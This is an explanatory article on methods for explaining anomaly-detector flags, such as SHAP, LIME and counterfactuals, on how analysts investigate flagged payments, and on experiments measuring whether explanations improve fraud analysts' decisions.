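SHAP can also correct for some of an autoencoder's misleading errors. The method in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) takes the features with the largest errors and computes which inputs influenced the autoencoder's copy of each one. In the broken-sensor case, this would show that the second sensor's reading of 3 had pulled the copy of the first sensor's reading away from 0.

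The analyst usually sees a bar chart of features that raised or lowered the score. Shapley values are a good choice for calculating these contributions in tables with up to a few hundred features, and for comparing detectors of different types, but they can be slow. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, worked on risk-scoring models that must explain a payment within milliseconds, so they trained a second model to predict the Shapley values in one step. It agreed with the slow calculation on the most important feature about 90% of the time when the reference was all zeros, but only 53% of the time when the references were counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the item that the model scores differently.

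### A simple model around one item

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, replaces the detector with a linear model that is valid only near the flagged item. The program makes many slightly altered copies $z_k$ of the item, has the detector score them, and fits a linear formula to the scores. Copies close to the original get a larger weight $\pi(z_k)$:

$$\min_{w_0,\,w} \sum_k \pi(z_k)\,\bigl(o(z_k) - w_0 - w \cdot z_k\bigr)^2$$

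The analyst sees the coefficients $w$, which show how fast the score rises or falls as each feature increases. For the sensor readings of 1.5 and −1.5, they are about +30 and −30. A lower first reading or a higher second one would therefore make the pair look more normal, which the Shapley bars don't show. The coefficients hold only for small changes. Lowering the first reading by a full standard deviation cuts the score by about 25, not 30.

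LIME's copies are random, so two runs on the same item can give different coefficients. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists this instability as a drawback of LIME, along with the need to choose how many features the linear model may use. It also finds LIME slower than SHAP, whereas *Evaluating the Intrinsic Interpretability of Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching* (Szekeres-Kovács, 2026) describes SHAP as significantly slower than LIME. They probably disagree because they refer to different versions of SHAP. *Statistical and Structural Approaches* compares LIME with fast versions written for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees. A version that works with any detector is slower because it has to rescore each item hundreds or thousands of times.

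LIME is worth choosing when the analyst wants to know whether a value is too high or too low and can run it several times to see which coefficients persist.

### Showing the features one at a time

All these methods can give an analyst a long list of features. Siddiqui and colleagues instead reveal the features one by one, starting with the most important, until the analyst has seen enough to decide. They call the ordered list a sequential feature explanation. The method works with any density-based detector that can compute the density $f$ for a subset of the features. In the table, $E$ is the set of features already chosen, and a lower density means a more unusual item.

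| Method | Feature chosen next |
|---|---|
| Independent marginal (IndMarg) | lowest $f(x_j)$, the value that is rarest by itself |
| Sequential marginal (SeqMarg) | lowest $f(x_E, x_j)$, the value that is rarest together with those already chosen |
| Independent dropout (IndDO) | largest $f(x_{-j}) - f(x)$, the feature whose removal makes the full item look most normal |
| Sequential dropout (SeqDO) | highest $f(x_{-(E \cup \{j\})})$, the feature whose removal makes the remaining features look most normal |

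SeqMarg considers combinations of features only after it has chosen the first one. If we add a third, unrelated sensor with a reading of 2 to the mismatched pair, both marginal methods show that sensor first because its value is the rarest by itself, and the mismatch appears only after all three readings are visible. Independent dropout shows the mismatched pair first, since removing either of those two sensors makes the rest look fairly ordinary and removing the third changes almost nothing. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that SeqMarg's order can be arbitrarily far from the best one when two values are common separately but very rare together. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

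To compare the methods on a large scale, Siddiqui and colleagues built a simulated analyst. They took seven public datasets with known categories, treated some categories as anomalies, and created more than 10,000 test sets. For every possible subset of features, they trained a random forest on labelled data to estimate the probability that an item is normal given only those features. The simulated analyst detects an anomaly when this probability falls to a set threshold, and they averaged the results over thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They scored each method by the minimum feature prefix, which is the number of features the program has to reveal before the analyst detects the anomaly, so lower scores are better and the best possible score is 1.

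All four methods needed fewer features than a random order, often far fewer. The marginal methods were never significantly worse than the dropout methods and were significantly better on four of the seven datasets. On data from the space shuttle, the marginal methods came close to the best possible result, while the dropout methods were closer to a random order. In a separate test with about 620,000 network connections, 4,000 of them intrusions, the simulated analyst needed about one feature on average with either marginal method.

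SeqMarg and IndMarg did almost equally well on the seven datasets. On most of them, unlike in the sensor example, one well-chosen feature was enough to detect an anomaly, so combinations hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced the detector's density with the simulated analyst's own probabilities, SeqMarg often beat IndMarg and nearly matched the best possible result on all but one dataset. SeqMarg also did better on two datasets with 36 and 50 features. A later version of the study added a search for the best feature order according to the detector's density. This search never beat SeqMarg, probably because the detector and the simulated analyst differed on what was unusual, and optimising harder for the detector made that difference matter more.

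Siddiqui and colleagues recommend SeqMarg, which is a sensible default when an analyst has little time for each flag. However, the test covers only real anomalies, while analysts spend most of the day on false positives. Seeing the most suspicious features first may not help them clear a false positive. The test also measures the detector and the explanation together, so a perfectly faithful explanation would get a poor result if the detector flagged an item for an irrelevant reason.

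### Similar normal items and counterfactuals

An analyst may find it easier to compare two items than to read a list of numbers, so a program can display the closest normal items beside the flagged one. For the mismatched sensors, a plain search by distance would return mornings when both readings were close to average, which doesn't reveal the mismatch. If the program instead searched for mornings when the first sensor also showed about 1.5, the engineer would notice that the second was almost never below zero. Such comparisons work well when the analyst knows the data and the items are easy to look at, like payments, photographs and sensor records. The program needs a sensible definition of "closest" and access to past data, which privacy rules may restrict.

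A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have prevented the flag:

$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\| \quad \text{such that} \quad o(x') \le \text{threshold}$$

For the bank's night-time payment, one such change is moving the shop to the customer's home country. For the mismatched sensors and a threshold of 9, changing either the second reading to 0.22 or the first to −0.22 would have been enough, so the counterfactual doesn't show which sensor is at fault.

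Counterfactuals suit people who want to contest a decision, and are the kind of explanation the EU's Court of Justice suggested. They are less suitable as the only explanation for an analyst, because there may be several equally small changes, and some may be impossible in practice. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used counterfactuals as references for Shapley values, the explanations spread over many features and changed a lot after small changes to the input.

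### Text written by a language model

A language model can turn any of these results into sentences. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) describes a system for energy data that computes SHAP values and has a language model write the explanation. The analyst gets a short paragraph, which is quicker to read than a chart and can go straight into a case file.

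The language model's text can be wrong even when the SHAP values are right. The framework reports the fidelity of the SHAP values (how closely they add up to the model's output) and their stability under small changes. Both measures are calculated from the SHAP values, so they would not change if the text contained the wrong sensor or a made-up cause. A developer can check the text separately with a program that compares each feature, number and direction in it with the SHAP values. The interface that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used showed short, plain-language reasons derived from the Shapley values next to the chart, so an analyst could compare the two. Generated text is best kept for summaries and reports, with the underlying values always visible.

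### Four checks

**The tester can also remove the highlighted features and score the item again.** If the explanation is faithful, the score should fall much more than after removing the same number of randomly chosen features. The tester again has to decide what to put in place of the removed features, and a careless replacement can make a good explanation look weak. If the tester replaces the first of the mismatched readings with its average of 0, the score drops from 45 to 11.8, which is still above the threshold because 0 is also unusual alongside the second sensor's reading of −1.5. If the tester instead uses −1.35, the value expected given the second sensor's reading, the score drops to 2.25.

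*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) ran this check on six explanation methods for detectors of unusual sounds. It replaced the highlighted regions of a recording with the autoencoder's copy and measured how far the total error fell. A plain map of the errors from a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of its input, did best. But this test favours error maps, because they highlight exactly the places where the error is large. A saliency map, which shows where small changes affect the output most, best matched the true location of the anomaly. Its F-score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.63, against 0.55 for the best result from an ordinary autoencoder.

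**Repeat the explanation with small changes.** An analyst can't rely on an explanation that changes completely when a reading moves by a hundredth. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output:

$$\frac{\|\phi(x+\epsilon) - \phi(x)\|}{|f(x+\epsilon) - f(x)| + \delta}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the small change to the input, $f$ is the model's output and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high value means the explanation changes much more than the output. If the method uses random samples, the tester should first run it several times on the unchanged item to see how much the explanation varies from sampling alone.

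Checking that an explanation's values add up to the model's output does not replace this test. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the SHAP values added up almost perfectly in all 3,240 explanations, but the paper points out that the method guarantees this and that it is not evidence of stability. A stable explanation can also be wrong, since one that always names the same feature would pass the test every time.

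**One check compares the explanation with known causes.** Real anomalies rarely come with a record of which feature caused them, so researchers alter normal items instead. Takeishi and Kawahara changed one feature of a normal item, ran seven explanation methods, and recorded how high each ranked the altered feature, using six datasets and four detectors. Their measure, the mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if the altered feature always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

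The paper's own method, in which the detector finds the reference, was the best of the Shapley methods in most settings. On a dataset with 166 features, it scored between 0.95 and 0.97 for three of the four detectors, while a linear model in the style of LIME scored between 0.22 and 0.60. Changing only the reference in a SHAP calculation also made a large difference. On the five numerical datasets, using the nearest normal items as the reference scored higher than using general cluster centres in all 20 comparisons. On the sixth dataset, which had only yes-or-no features, using the nearest normal items was never better and once far worse, at 0.09 against 0.78.

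No method was reliable in every test. On network intrusion data with one of the detectors, Takeishi and Kawahara's method scored 0.56, while scoring each feature separately reached 0.87. They suggest that this simple approach often did well because they altered features independently of the rest of the item. Every method did poorly on the largest dataset, with 274 features, when the detector was a complicated neural network. In Takeishi's earlier test with cars, Shapley values ranked the altered feature first in 48% of trials, compared with 32% for raw errors. They ranked it among the top three in 80%, so an analyst should look at several of the top-ranked features.

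When an explanation doesn't match the known cause of an anomaly, the method may have described the detector wrongly, or the detector may have used the wrong clue. Removing the highlighted features helps to tell these apart, because the anomaly score will fall sharply if the detector relied on them.

**Comparing explanations from different methods.** If two methods that work differently identify the same features, an analyst has some reason for confidence, although both can share a fault such as a badly chosen reference. Szekeres-Kovács compared TCCM's own feature scores with SHAP values on tables of up to 700,001 rows, and concluded that the two can reveal different aspects of the detector and that analysts should use them together. The study averaged the scores over many anomalies before ranking the features, so the two may agree more or less closely on a single flag. For a second, slower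 detector, SHAP was limited to 50 altered copies per item, although one of the datasets had 290 features. The SHAP software's recommended setting, which Takeishi and Kawahara used, would have meant more than 2,600 copies for that dataset, so those SHAP values were probably rough.

Most of the other recent comparisons concern ordinary prediction models, and they reach different conclusions about which method is best. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a new predictor from each method's explanations and measures how closely it matches the original model. SHAP ranked first of four methods and LIME last. But *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found little difference between SHAP and LIME in a faithfulness test. The violation rate varied far more between datasets than between methods. It was 6% for both methods on Californian house prices,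 but 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME on wine quality.

The results on stability conflict as well. SHAP was more stable than LIME in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, SHAP values changed more than LIME's when the researchers grouped numerical values into ranges, but many of LIME's changes were smaller than its normal variation between runs. An organisation should therefore test a method on its own detector and data before choosing it. These checks assume that nobody has designed the detector to produce misleading explanations.

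An explanation that passes these tests may still be of little use to an analyst. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley values on similar tests, then showed the explanations to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The version that used zeros as its reference did best when the researchers removed the highlighted features, but participants rated it as confusing. None of the technical measures predicted which explanations people would find clear.

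## Investigating a flagged item with its explanation

An explanation helps an analyst decide where to look first, but most of the evidence that settles a case is in records the detector never used.

### The procedure

A reasonable procedure has six steps. It rests mainly on how analysts describe their work in interviews, not on a controlled trial.

1. Read the item before the score, and note anything that looks odd.
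2. Read the explanation and compare its top features with that note.
3. Write down one harmless and one harmful account of the highlighted features.
4. Look outside the detector's data for evidence that fits only one of the accounts.
5. Clear the item, act on it or, if the evidence is unclear, escalate it to someone with more time or access.
6. Record the decision and the reason for it.

Looking at the flagged item before its explanation gives the analyst an independent judgment to compare the explanation with. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 people who work with security tools. Participants said they compare the highlighted features with their own understanding of an attack, and that a mismatch leads them to suspect the tool or learn something new.

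Step 3 includes two accounts because people tend to look for evidence of what they already believe. Montambault and colleagues built an early version of PIXAL in which analysts could steer the program's search for patterns among the anomalies. Analysts who already had a cause in mind sometimes steered the search towards confirming it, and others made rushed and incorrect choices.

### An invented flag that the analyst clears

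This example adds some invented details to the €1,400 payment from the bank example. The customer lives in Madrid and the shop sells cameras in Osaka. The payment's anomaly score is 14.7, of which the amount contributes 6.2, the hour 4.6 and the country 3.9.

The customer may be on holiday and have bought a camera, or a thief may be using stolen card details in Japan. Both possibilities fit all three features, so studying the explanation for longer won't show which is true. The analyst looks at the rest of the account and finds that the customer paid for a flight to Osaka six weeks earlier. The shop's terminal also read the card's chip and accepted the PIN, which a thief with only the card number could not have supplied. The analyst clears the payment and records "customer travelling; flight and PIN checked".

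The explanation helped because it showed that 8.5 of the 14.7 points came from the hour and the country, and one trip accounts for both. In winter, three in the morning in Madrid is eleven in the morning in Osaka. The detector treats the two features as independent, so it counts the trip twice. An analyst who saw only a high score might have blocked the card over a false positive and left the customer stranded.

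### An invented flag that the analyst confirms

The second flag, also invented, comes from a detector that checks a company's outgoing payments. It flagged a payment of €18,200 to a supplier the company has used for ten years. The payment scored 10.3, just above the threshold of 10. The invoice matches the order and the goods have arrived, so an analyst with a long queue would probably clear the payment at this point.

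According to the explanation, the amount contributes only 1.4 and the weekday 1.6. The other 7.3 comes from the time since the supplier's bank details last changed, which was two days. Only one payment in 1,500 follows a change that closely. So the analyst opens the log of changes to supplier records, which nobody normally reads for a familiar supplier, and finds that a clerk changed the account number after receiving an email.

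The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have written the email. To find out, the analyst rings the supplier on the number in the original contract, because a number in the email could belong to the fraudster. The supplier has not changed banks, so the analyst stops the payment and reports the email to the security team.

Here the detector had found the fraud, but the analyst would have missed it without the explanation. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a million payments, explanations led the analyst to recognise 90% of flagged frauds instead of 80%, and to wrongly stop only 3% of flagged honest payments instead of 5%. The bank would then catch 90 more frauds and stop about 200 fewer honest payments. Only experiments with analysts can show whether explanations lead to such improvements.

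### Why an explanation is not evidence of wrongdoing

An anomaly detector's explanation shows why an item is unusual. Whether a feature is evidence of fraud depends on something else, namely how much more common it is among frauds than among honest payments:

$$\frac{P(\text{fraud} \mid E)}{P(\text{honest} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{fraud})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{fraud})}{P(E \mid \text{honest})}$$

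Here $E$ is a piece of evidence. Payments at three in the morning are rare, which raises their score. But if they are just as rare among frauds, the last fraction is 1 and the hour is not evidence of fraud. A detector that learns without labels cannot estimate $P(E \mid \text{fraud})$.

The PIN, by contrast, was not among the detector's three features, so it adds information that the score did not contain. Suppose the customer entered the correct PIN in 60% of the honest payments that the detector flags and in 3% of the fraudulent ones. A correct PIN then divides the odds of fraud by 20. In the earlier example, 8.3% of flagged payments were fraudulent, so a correct PIN lowers the probability of fraud to about 0.4%.

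An analyst can also mistake the explanation for a second reason for suspicion, in addition to the score. The explanation only divides up the score, so counting both means counting the same facts twice.

A correct explanation can still be trivial. In the sales data that Montambault and colleagues used to demonstrate PIXAL, tables, machines and copiers had high anomaly scores. PIXAL traced the scores to these products' high cost and price, which anyone who sells them would already know. In the scenario, the analyst notes the finding but leaves it out of the report to management.

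### Cases the detector never flagged

Explaining flags can't directly help analysts catch frauds that score below the threshold, because nobody reviews those cases. The analysts' recall therefore can't exceed the detector's, no matter how good the explanations are.

An analyst can still use a confirmed case to search for similar ones. After the phone call to the supplier, the next step is to list every supplier whose bank details changed in the past few months. One of them might have received a payment three weeks after the change, and the detector scored that payment below 10 because the gap was longer than in the confirmed case.

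*eX2* (Arnaldo, Lam and Veeramachaneni, 2019) automates this kind of search. The program explains each outlier by its most influential features and plots it against the other items on pairs of those features. When the analyst confirms a threat, the program recommends the items nearest to it, using only those features. In data from an online application, the top outlier was a user who had paid with four credit cards and changed the delivery address more than 90 times. The program then suggested five other users with many address changes.

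The search is useful because the detector's ranking was poor on that data. Only two of its top 100 outliers were among the 318 known account takeovers. On a set of credit card payments, 48 of the top 100 were fraudulent. Arnaldo and colleagues simulated investigations of up to 500 top outliers. They revealed the true label of each one and added ten recommendations for every confirmed threat. Precision improved on all four datasets, most for the card payments and a set of network intrusions. The simulated analyst never made a mistake, so a real one would probably gain less.

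Similar past cases can also reveal earlier misses. A practitioner in the study by Mink and colleagues said that if a tool flagged network packets identical to some it had let through before, they would investigate the earlier packets too. But all these searches start from a known case, so they will miss a fraud that resembles no confirmed case.

### What analysts say they need

Montambault and colleagues interviewed six analysts, who said their tools gave poor support for grouping similar anomalies, inspecting them, and reporting the results to managers. Single anomalies were of little use in a report because managers can't act on them without a broader explanation. One participant in a later round of interviews said that a business first wants to know whether the anomaly will happen again and how to prevent it.

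PIXAL describes groups of anomalies by shared conditions, such as sales in Boston between November and January on days with heavy rain or snow. Three analysts who saw a demonstration all said PIXAL would help them in their jobs, though one wanted to adjust the date ranges to match financial quarters. Their responses are weak evidence that PIXAL is useful, because the researchers guided the demonstration and chose the example.

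Mink and colleagues showed their 18 participants four kinds of explanation. Sixteen thought that similar past examples would help, 16 said the same of the flagged object's history, 15 of highlighted features, and 14 of a confidence score. Two thought none of the four would be enough.

Ten participants wanted explanations to check whether the tool was right, and nine wanted them to understand the security event itself. Nobody said the confidence score helped them understand the event. For that, participants asked for context, such as who might be attacking and why, what happened in similar cases, and which addresses or ports to block. They wanted the similar cases to be recent and from their own network. One participant doubted the value of suggested actions because the participant's team already had approved instructions for each type of incident.

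Some also worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false positive. Most of the tools they discussed were classifiers that separate malicious from harmless activity, so the results apply only partly to anomaly detectors. Analysts probably need context even more when an alert shows only a departure from normal.

Newer work reports similar findings. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study with 24 participants, analysts called a confidence score alone "helpful but insufficient", particularly for ambiguous or high-risk alerts. They liked brief explanations that they could expand for more detail. Several hesitated to trust free-form text, although they found it quick to read. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research,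 lists persistent barriers that include poor integration with existing tools and explanations that don't match the concepts analysts work with.

*PROVEX* (2025) shows what a better match could look like. It explains alerts from a detector that analyses chains of events on a computer. In its sample report, a web server starts a command shell, an event the detector had never observed. The shell then reads a sensitive file and connects to an outside machine. A security analyst can check each event in the logs. The evidence that this helps consists of comments from peers and the developers' own analysis of one attack.

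### Grouping flags by their explanations

If 40 flags have the same cause, an analyst shouldn't have to investigate it 40 times. *Explaining Anomalies in Groups with Characterizing Subspace Rules* (Macha and Akoglu, 2017) introduces x-PACS, a method that finds such groups and describes each with a short rule. It needs a set of items already marked as anomalous and a set of normal ones.

The method first looks for ranges of single features that contain many anomalies, then combines them into ranges of two or more features. It keeps the combinations that contain enough anomalies and few normal items, and tightens the boundary around each. From these candidate rules, it selects the set that describes all the anomalies in the fewest bits. This favors rules that cover many anomalies without duplicating other rules or including normal items.

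Macha and Akoglu illustrate this with photographs of people. The 82 normal ones show people in black T-shirts without sunglasses or beards. Eight of the nine anomalies show someone with sunglasses, a white T-shirt or both, and the ninth shows a man with a beard. The method found two overlapping groups and left the bearded man as an isolated outlier.

*From Explanation to Action* (Ding, Seleznev and colleagues, 2023) describes ALARM, a system for fraud analysts that incorporates x-PACS. ALARM groups flagged items by their explanations, so two payments of very different sizes can be in the same group if both stand out for the same reason. The analyst inspects a group on charts and decides whether it is fraud or something harmless, such as a rise in sales at Christmas. For a fraudulent group, ALARM proposes up to three rules, which the analyst can edit and add to the bank's rule database. For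 each rule, it shows the share of the group that the rule catches and the share of normal items that the rule does not flag.

Three fraud analysts from Capital One, an American bank, tried ALARM. On simulated data, they took about six minutes to write a rule with it, compared with eight using their usual spreadsheets and queries, but the rules they wrote with their usual tools caught more of the anomalies. They used their usual tools first, apparently on the same group of anomalies, so practice may explain the time saved. On 374 real card transactions, they again took about six minutes with ALARM, and their rules caught more fraud than the bank's existing rule but also matched slightly more legitimate payments. With only three participants, these results are only a first indication.

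Grouping also carries a risk, because a few frauds may share an explanation with many harmless items, and an analyst who clears the whole group will miss the frauds. It is safer to check several items from different parts of a group, including those with the highest scores.

### Feeding verdicts back to the detector

An analyst's recorded reasons can also improve later flags. *Sintel* (2022) describes a system that stores analysts' annotations in a database, where later teams can see why someone made a decision, and uses those annotations to retrain the detector. "False positive" is a poor label for retraining because it doesn't distinguish a faulty sensor from a customer on holiday.

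The simplest form of feedback is a rule for a known harmless cause. *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (2026) studies a Jacquard loom, a machine that weaves patterned cloth, and adds a rule that suppresses alerts when sensor readings indicate that the loom is idling. Idling is easy to recognise, so the rule is fairly safe, though it would also hide a fault that occurs only while the loom idles. *PUPAE* (2024) suggests looking for such causes systematically by checking whether most false alarms have similar explanations, but leaves this for future work.

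If the harmless cause is too complicated for a rule, developers can retrain the detector on the cleared items as examples of normal data. A handful of them will hardly affect a model trained on thousands of others. van de Werken (2025), in *Reducing uninteresting anomalies*, a master's thesis at Delft, solves this by creating artificial examples. For numerical features, the method takes a cleared item $x_i$ and a similar cleared item $x_j$ and places a new one at a random point between them:

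$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda (x_j - x_i), \quad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Van de Werken tested this with four types of detector on two datasets, one of cyberattacks and one of medical diagnoses. In favourable conditions, the retrained detectors accepted around 90% of the uninteresting anomalies as normal, with only a small loss of accuracy on the other items. The method needed at least about 50 cleared examples. Without the artificial examples, a detector could need thousands, depending on the size of its training data.

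Conditions were favourable when the harmless anomalies were clearly different from the harmful ones. The thesis gives the example of a detector that is meant to find cancerous liver cells but also flags stray blood cells. Blood cells look very different from both healthy and cancerous liver cells, so the detector can learn to ignore them and still find the cancer.

The holiday payment from Osaka does not meet this condition. A thief's payment could have the same amount, hour and country. If the bank retrained its detector on 50 such payments, the detector would learn to accept large payments from Japan at night, including fraudulent ones. The flight and the PIN separated the two cases, but the detector has neither, so the bank would have to add them as features before retraining.

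Analysts' mistakes also enter the training data. In the example of a million payments, the analyst cleared about 9,670 flags, of which 180 were frauds. Retraining on all the cleared flags would teach the detector to treat those frauds as normal, and artificial examples would multiply the error. A bank can limit the damage by retraining only on clearances backed by recorded outside evidence, then checking that the new detector still flags the frauds the bank has already confirmed.

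## Measuring whether explanations improve analysts' decisions

In three studies on tables of data, published between 2019 and 2022, people who saw an explanation decided about as well as people who saw only the score. Heat maps on photographs did help factory workers and radiologists in a 2024 study, but other experiments show that a misplaced highlight can make people miss a fault.

### Designing the test

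Suppose the bank wants to know whether to display feature attributions beside the score. It can take old flags whose outcome it knows and show them to analysts who have never seen them. It divides the flags at random among four versions of the screen, which researchers call arms:

| Arm | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Data only | The payment and the customer's history |
| Score | The data and the score |
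| Explanation | The data, the score and the features that raised or lowered it |
| Sham explanation | The data, the score and a list of random or irrelevant features in the same format |

The effect of the explanation is the difference in results between the explanation arm and the score arm. Without a score arm, evaluators can mistake an improvement due to the score for an effect of the explanation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, gives the example of an experiment in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen better with a model's prediction and its explanation than with neither. None of them saw the prediction alone, so the whole improvement may have come from the prediction.

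A sham explanation works like a placebo in a drug trial. A panel of coloured bars might make analysts slow down and think harder, whatever features it lists. If a sham improves decisions as much as a real explanation does, the improvement doesn't come from the real explanation's content. The bank should use shams only on old cases, because in live work they could mislead an analyst about a real customer.

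The participants should be working analysts doing their actual task. Researchers often ask volunteers to guess a model's output from its explanation instead, which is easier to organise. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite Buçinca and others, who found that success at such guessing did not predict whether explanations helped people with a real task.

The test should contain the same share of frauds as the analysts' queue, which was 8.3% at the bank. If half the flags in the test are frauds, analysts who expect one in twelve will probably clear too many frauds.

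A realistic share of frauds makes the test long. The number of frauds needed in each arm is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of frauds that analysts catch in the two arms. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a change from 49% to 39%, each arm needs about 380 frauds. If 8.3% of flags are frauds, that means 4,600 flags per arm, which take 77 hours to review at a minute per flag. Few organisations can spare that much of their analysts' time, so tests are often too small to detect a difference of ten percentage points.

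With enough analysts, the bank can randomly assign each one to an arm. If it has only three, it should randomly assign the flags to arms instead and mix the arms within each session, because practice or boredom can look like an effect of the explanation when the arms run one after another.

### Counting the cost of each error

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right, and it treats all errors as equally bad. Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with an online retailer and measured the money lost through wrong decisions instead. Their measure, percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue that the analysts' errors cost the shop:

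$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\sum_{\text{honest, blocked}} (\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{fraud, approved}} \alpha\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{honest}} (1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of payment $i$. An honest customer's future purchases are worth $\lambda = 3$ times the current one. If an analyst blocks an honest payment, the shop has a $\beta = 0.5$ chance of losing the sale and a $\delta = 0.1$ chance of losing the customer, so the expected loss is 0.8 times the payment's value. An approved fraud costs $\alpha = 3$ times its value, because the shop loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. The researchers based these values on the shop's data and on conversations with its analysts.

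Suppose two analysts each review 100 payments of €100, of which 15 are fraudulent:

| | Frauds approved | Honest payments blocked | Accuracy | Percent dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 15 | 0 | 85% | 13.2% |
| Blocks many payments | 4 | 18 | 78% | 7.8% |

The analyst who approves everything is more accurate but costs the shop €4,500, compared with €2,640 for the other, so anyone who compared them on accuracy alone would choose the wrong one.

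The test should also record how long each decision takes, how often analysts escalate a case and how confident they feel. It should count how often analysts follow correct scores separately from how often they follow wrong ones. Over-reliance means following a wrong score without enough checking. An explanation that makes analysts follow the score more often can raise both average accuracy and over-reliance, because most scores are right.

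### Early experiments with SHAP and students

Weerts and colleagues ran two experiments in 2019 with 159 participants, none of whom were fraud analysts. The 102 undergraduates in the first experiment judged ten alerts from the income model twice, first with only the model's confidence score and then with SHAP values added. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP values and 61% with them.

A difference can fail to reach significance because a study is small, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. It ruled out an effect of more than five percentage points in either direction. The students' ratings of their mental effort were also equivalent, at 4.7 without SHAP values and 4.8 with them on a nine-point scale. However, the design may have favoured a finding of no difference, since people who have just given an answer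 tend to stick to it.

In the second experiment, 57 people, mostly graduate students, saw each alert only once, with or without SHAP values. This time the model predicted pupils' mathematics results from 13 features. SHAP values again made no significant difference to accuracy, but the results were compatible with anything from halving the odds of a correct answer to more than doubling them.

SHAP values did change what participants thought about. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants without SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 with them. An explanation can therefore draw attention to a neglected feature without improving the decision. According to their written reflections, the students in the first experiment relied most on the pieces of data themselves and then on the confidence score. Weerts and colleagues found this worrying because such scores often don't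 match the true frequency of errors.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

In 2021, Jesus and colleagues tested three professional analysts on payments from an online retailer, half of which were fraudulent. With only the data, the analysts were right 62% of the time and took 60 seconds per payment. When they also saw the model's score, they took 45 seconds, but their accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as tossing a coin. When they saw an explanation as well, they were right between 57% and 60% of the time and took between 43 and 50 seconds.

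The difference between the explanation arms and the score arm was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that explanations undid most of the harm the score caused. The researchers designed the explanation arms to detect differences of about 15 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a smaller effect.

The study compared three explanation methods: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which works only for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed six of the model's 111 features, and these often differed between methods. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53.0% of their listed features, SHAP and LIME 41.0%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter only 23.5%, or fewer than two of the six. LIME, which the analysts liked least, used only 34 of the 111 features across all payments, and one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations.

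Although the methods gave analysts largely different reasons, accuracy varied by only about three points between methods. The reasons therefore probably had little influence on the analysts' decisions. A sham arm would have tested this directly, but the experiment didn't have one.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and the same retailer, but made it more like the analysts' real job. They kept the real 15% fraud rate among reviewed payments and used 500 payments per arm. Analysts could approve a payment, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague. The researchers counted each escalation as a correct decision that took ten extra minutes. They also added two kinds of sham explanation. One listed random features from the model, and the other listed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the last two digits of an internet address or whether the amount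 contained a 4.

| What the analysts saw | Frauds caught | Honest payments blocked | Accuracy | Percent dollar regret | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 48.6% | 18.7% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 38.4% | 10.6% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 40.5% | 12.1% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 38.7% | 8.0% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
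| With random features | 38.7% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | 29.9% | 9.5% | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

The score saved analysts time and led them to block fewer legitimate payments. Escalations fell from 5.9% of payments to 2.2%, which at ten minutes each accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per decision. Percent dollar regret barely changed because analysts caught no more frauds, and missing a fraud costs more than blocking a legitimate payment.

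Adding an explanation to the score did not significantly improve any measure of correct decisions. It slowed the analysts down, significantly for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. The sham explanations gave much the same results as the real ones. The researchers also recalculated the losses with many other cost values and found no significant difference between arms with any of them.

Most worryingly, analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with real explanations. This difference was not significant either, but each arm contained only about 75 frauds, so a fall of ten points means seven or eight more frauds missed. By the formula above, a reliable test of such a fall would need five times as many frauds in each arm. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations made analysts miss more fraud.

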